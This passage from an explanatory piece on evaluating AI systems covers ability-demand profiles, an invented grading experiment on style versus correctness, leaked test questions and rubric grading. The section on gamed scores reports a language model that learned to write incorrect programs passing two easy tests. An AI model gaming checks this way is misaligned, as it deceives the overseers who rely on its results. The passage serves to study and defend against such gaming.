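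One method rates test questions by what they demand on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding of other minds. Each scale has a written guide for rating a question from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a small panel of people. Fifteen models then answered the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

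Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't help. Simple averages would wrongly suggest success, because the model's is 2.25 and the question's is 1.25.

The researchers trained a program on the demand ratings to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They measured its accuracy by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the wording of the questions did just as well on familiar tasks, but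 its score fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks.

The method was less successful with OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. Most leading models now do the same, so this is where the method would be most useful. On new benchmarks, the score was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1. The researchers partly attribute this to a lack of questions hard enough to challenge such models. The models in the study were already old when it appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

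The profiles may also help settle the debate over whether AI can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) explains that studies with opposite conclusions had often used tests of very different difficulty. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated the demands of 19,535 test questions. All of them required some language ability, but 97% required only level 1 or 2. Good writing therefore distinguishes models poorly, because a model may write well enough for nearly all of these questions and still lack the knowledge or reasoning to answer them.

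### An experiment that separates style from correctness

Some tests depend on a grader's opinion, so it helps to know how much style affects that opinion. The style control used in AI rankings estimates this from votes on the answers models happened to give. An experiment can instead vary style and correctness independently.

The researcher takes questions with known answers and writes a correct and a wrong answer to each. The researcher writes each answer in two versions, one plain and one ornate, that make the same claims. Graders see one version per question, chosen at random, and decide whether to accept it. The following acceptance rates are invented.

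| | Plain | Ornate | Effect of ornate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| Wrong | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| Effect of correctness | +50 | +35 | |

Correctness raises acceptance by an average of (50 + 35) / 2 = 42.5 percentage points across the two styles. Ornate style raises it by an average of (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points across correct and wrong answers. Correctness affects these graders' decisions much more than style does, but ornate style helps wrong answers 15 points more than correct ones, so the graders are worse at telling right from wrong when the writing is ornate.

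A bias of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose that model A writes plainly and is right 60% of the time, while model B writes ornately and is right 40% of the time. The graders would accept

A: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

B: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 55% = 69%

so the less accurate model would win. But a researcher who knows the four acceptance rates can work backwards:

share correct = (overall acceptance − acceptance of wrong answers) / (acceptance of correct answers − acceptance of wrong answers)

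This gives (60 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.6 for A and (69 − 55) / (90 − 55) = 0.4 for B. The correction works only if the graders judge the models' answers as they judged the experimental ones. It could fail if the models' wrong answers are more plausible than those the researcher wrote.

The experiment also needs enough ratings. With 100 in each of the four groups, the standard error would be about 4 points for the average effect of style and 8 points for the 15-point difference. The average effect would be clear, but the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each group, both standard errors would halve.

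### Narrow tests, leaked questions and gamed scores

Tasks with checkable results are a narrow sample of what people want from AI. Kelly and colleagues left out image generation because they wanted answers they could grade objectively. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they examined required no understanding of other minds. A system could therefore do well across many tests and still be bad at calming an angry customer. Ability profiles show such gaps, but people still have to write the questions that would fill them.

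Test questions can also leak into training data. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Zhou and colleagues rate how unusual each question is, because a model is more likely to have seen questions similar to common ones. Neither approach is a complete defence, because unpublished questions may eventually leak and a question that looks unusual can still be in the training data.

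A system may also learn whatever earns a reward. Hans's questioners gave him bread or carrots for stopping at the right moment, and he learned to watch their heads. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' language model learned to write incorrect programs that passed two easy tests. Pfungst fixed the problem with Hans by keeping the answer from the questioner, so that the horse had no cues to follow. The equivalent for AI is to score the final version on tests that were not used in its training and that it cannot see.

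How easily a system can game a score also depends on how much the scorer checks. A program can easily pass two test cases and still be wrong. Getting a false proof past a proof checker such as Isabelle is far harder, although someone still has to check that the proved statement is the intended one.

### Work without an answer key

Advice, essays and research plans have no single correct answer, but they can contain definite mistakes. Testers can plant mistakes and see whether graders notice, as Wu and Aji did with the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. This shows which graders can be trusted to catch errors of that kind, but not whether they can recognise unusually good advice.

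Another approach replaces one overall impression with many specific judgments. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of health advice, OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for 5,000 conversations, such as whether the answer told the user to seek emergency care. A model then checked each answer against its criteria. Elegant writing has less influence on these specific judgments than on a mark out of ten. However, a list of criteria can miss a danger its author did not foresee, and developers can train a model to satisfy the list.

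Ability profiles are an indirect way to test capability. The workplace study uses them to judge whether AI is suitable for a job's tasks without grading each piece of work. But few of its test questions made demands at level 4 and none reached level 5, so it provides little evidence about the hardest work.

The most convincing test of a plan is to carry it out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with research ideas. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned an idea written by either an expert or a language model, and spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Reviewers had rated the AI ideas higher on paper. When reviewers judged the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, and the AI's advantage disappeared. The language model is now old, so the result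 may not hold for current systems. Repeating the study with a new model would take thousands of hours of skilled work. AI agents could carry out the projects instead, but then any failure might be due to the agent rather than the idea.
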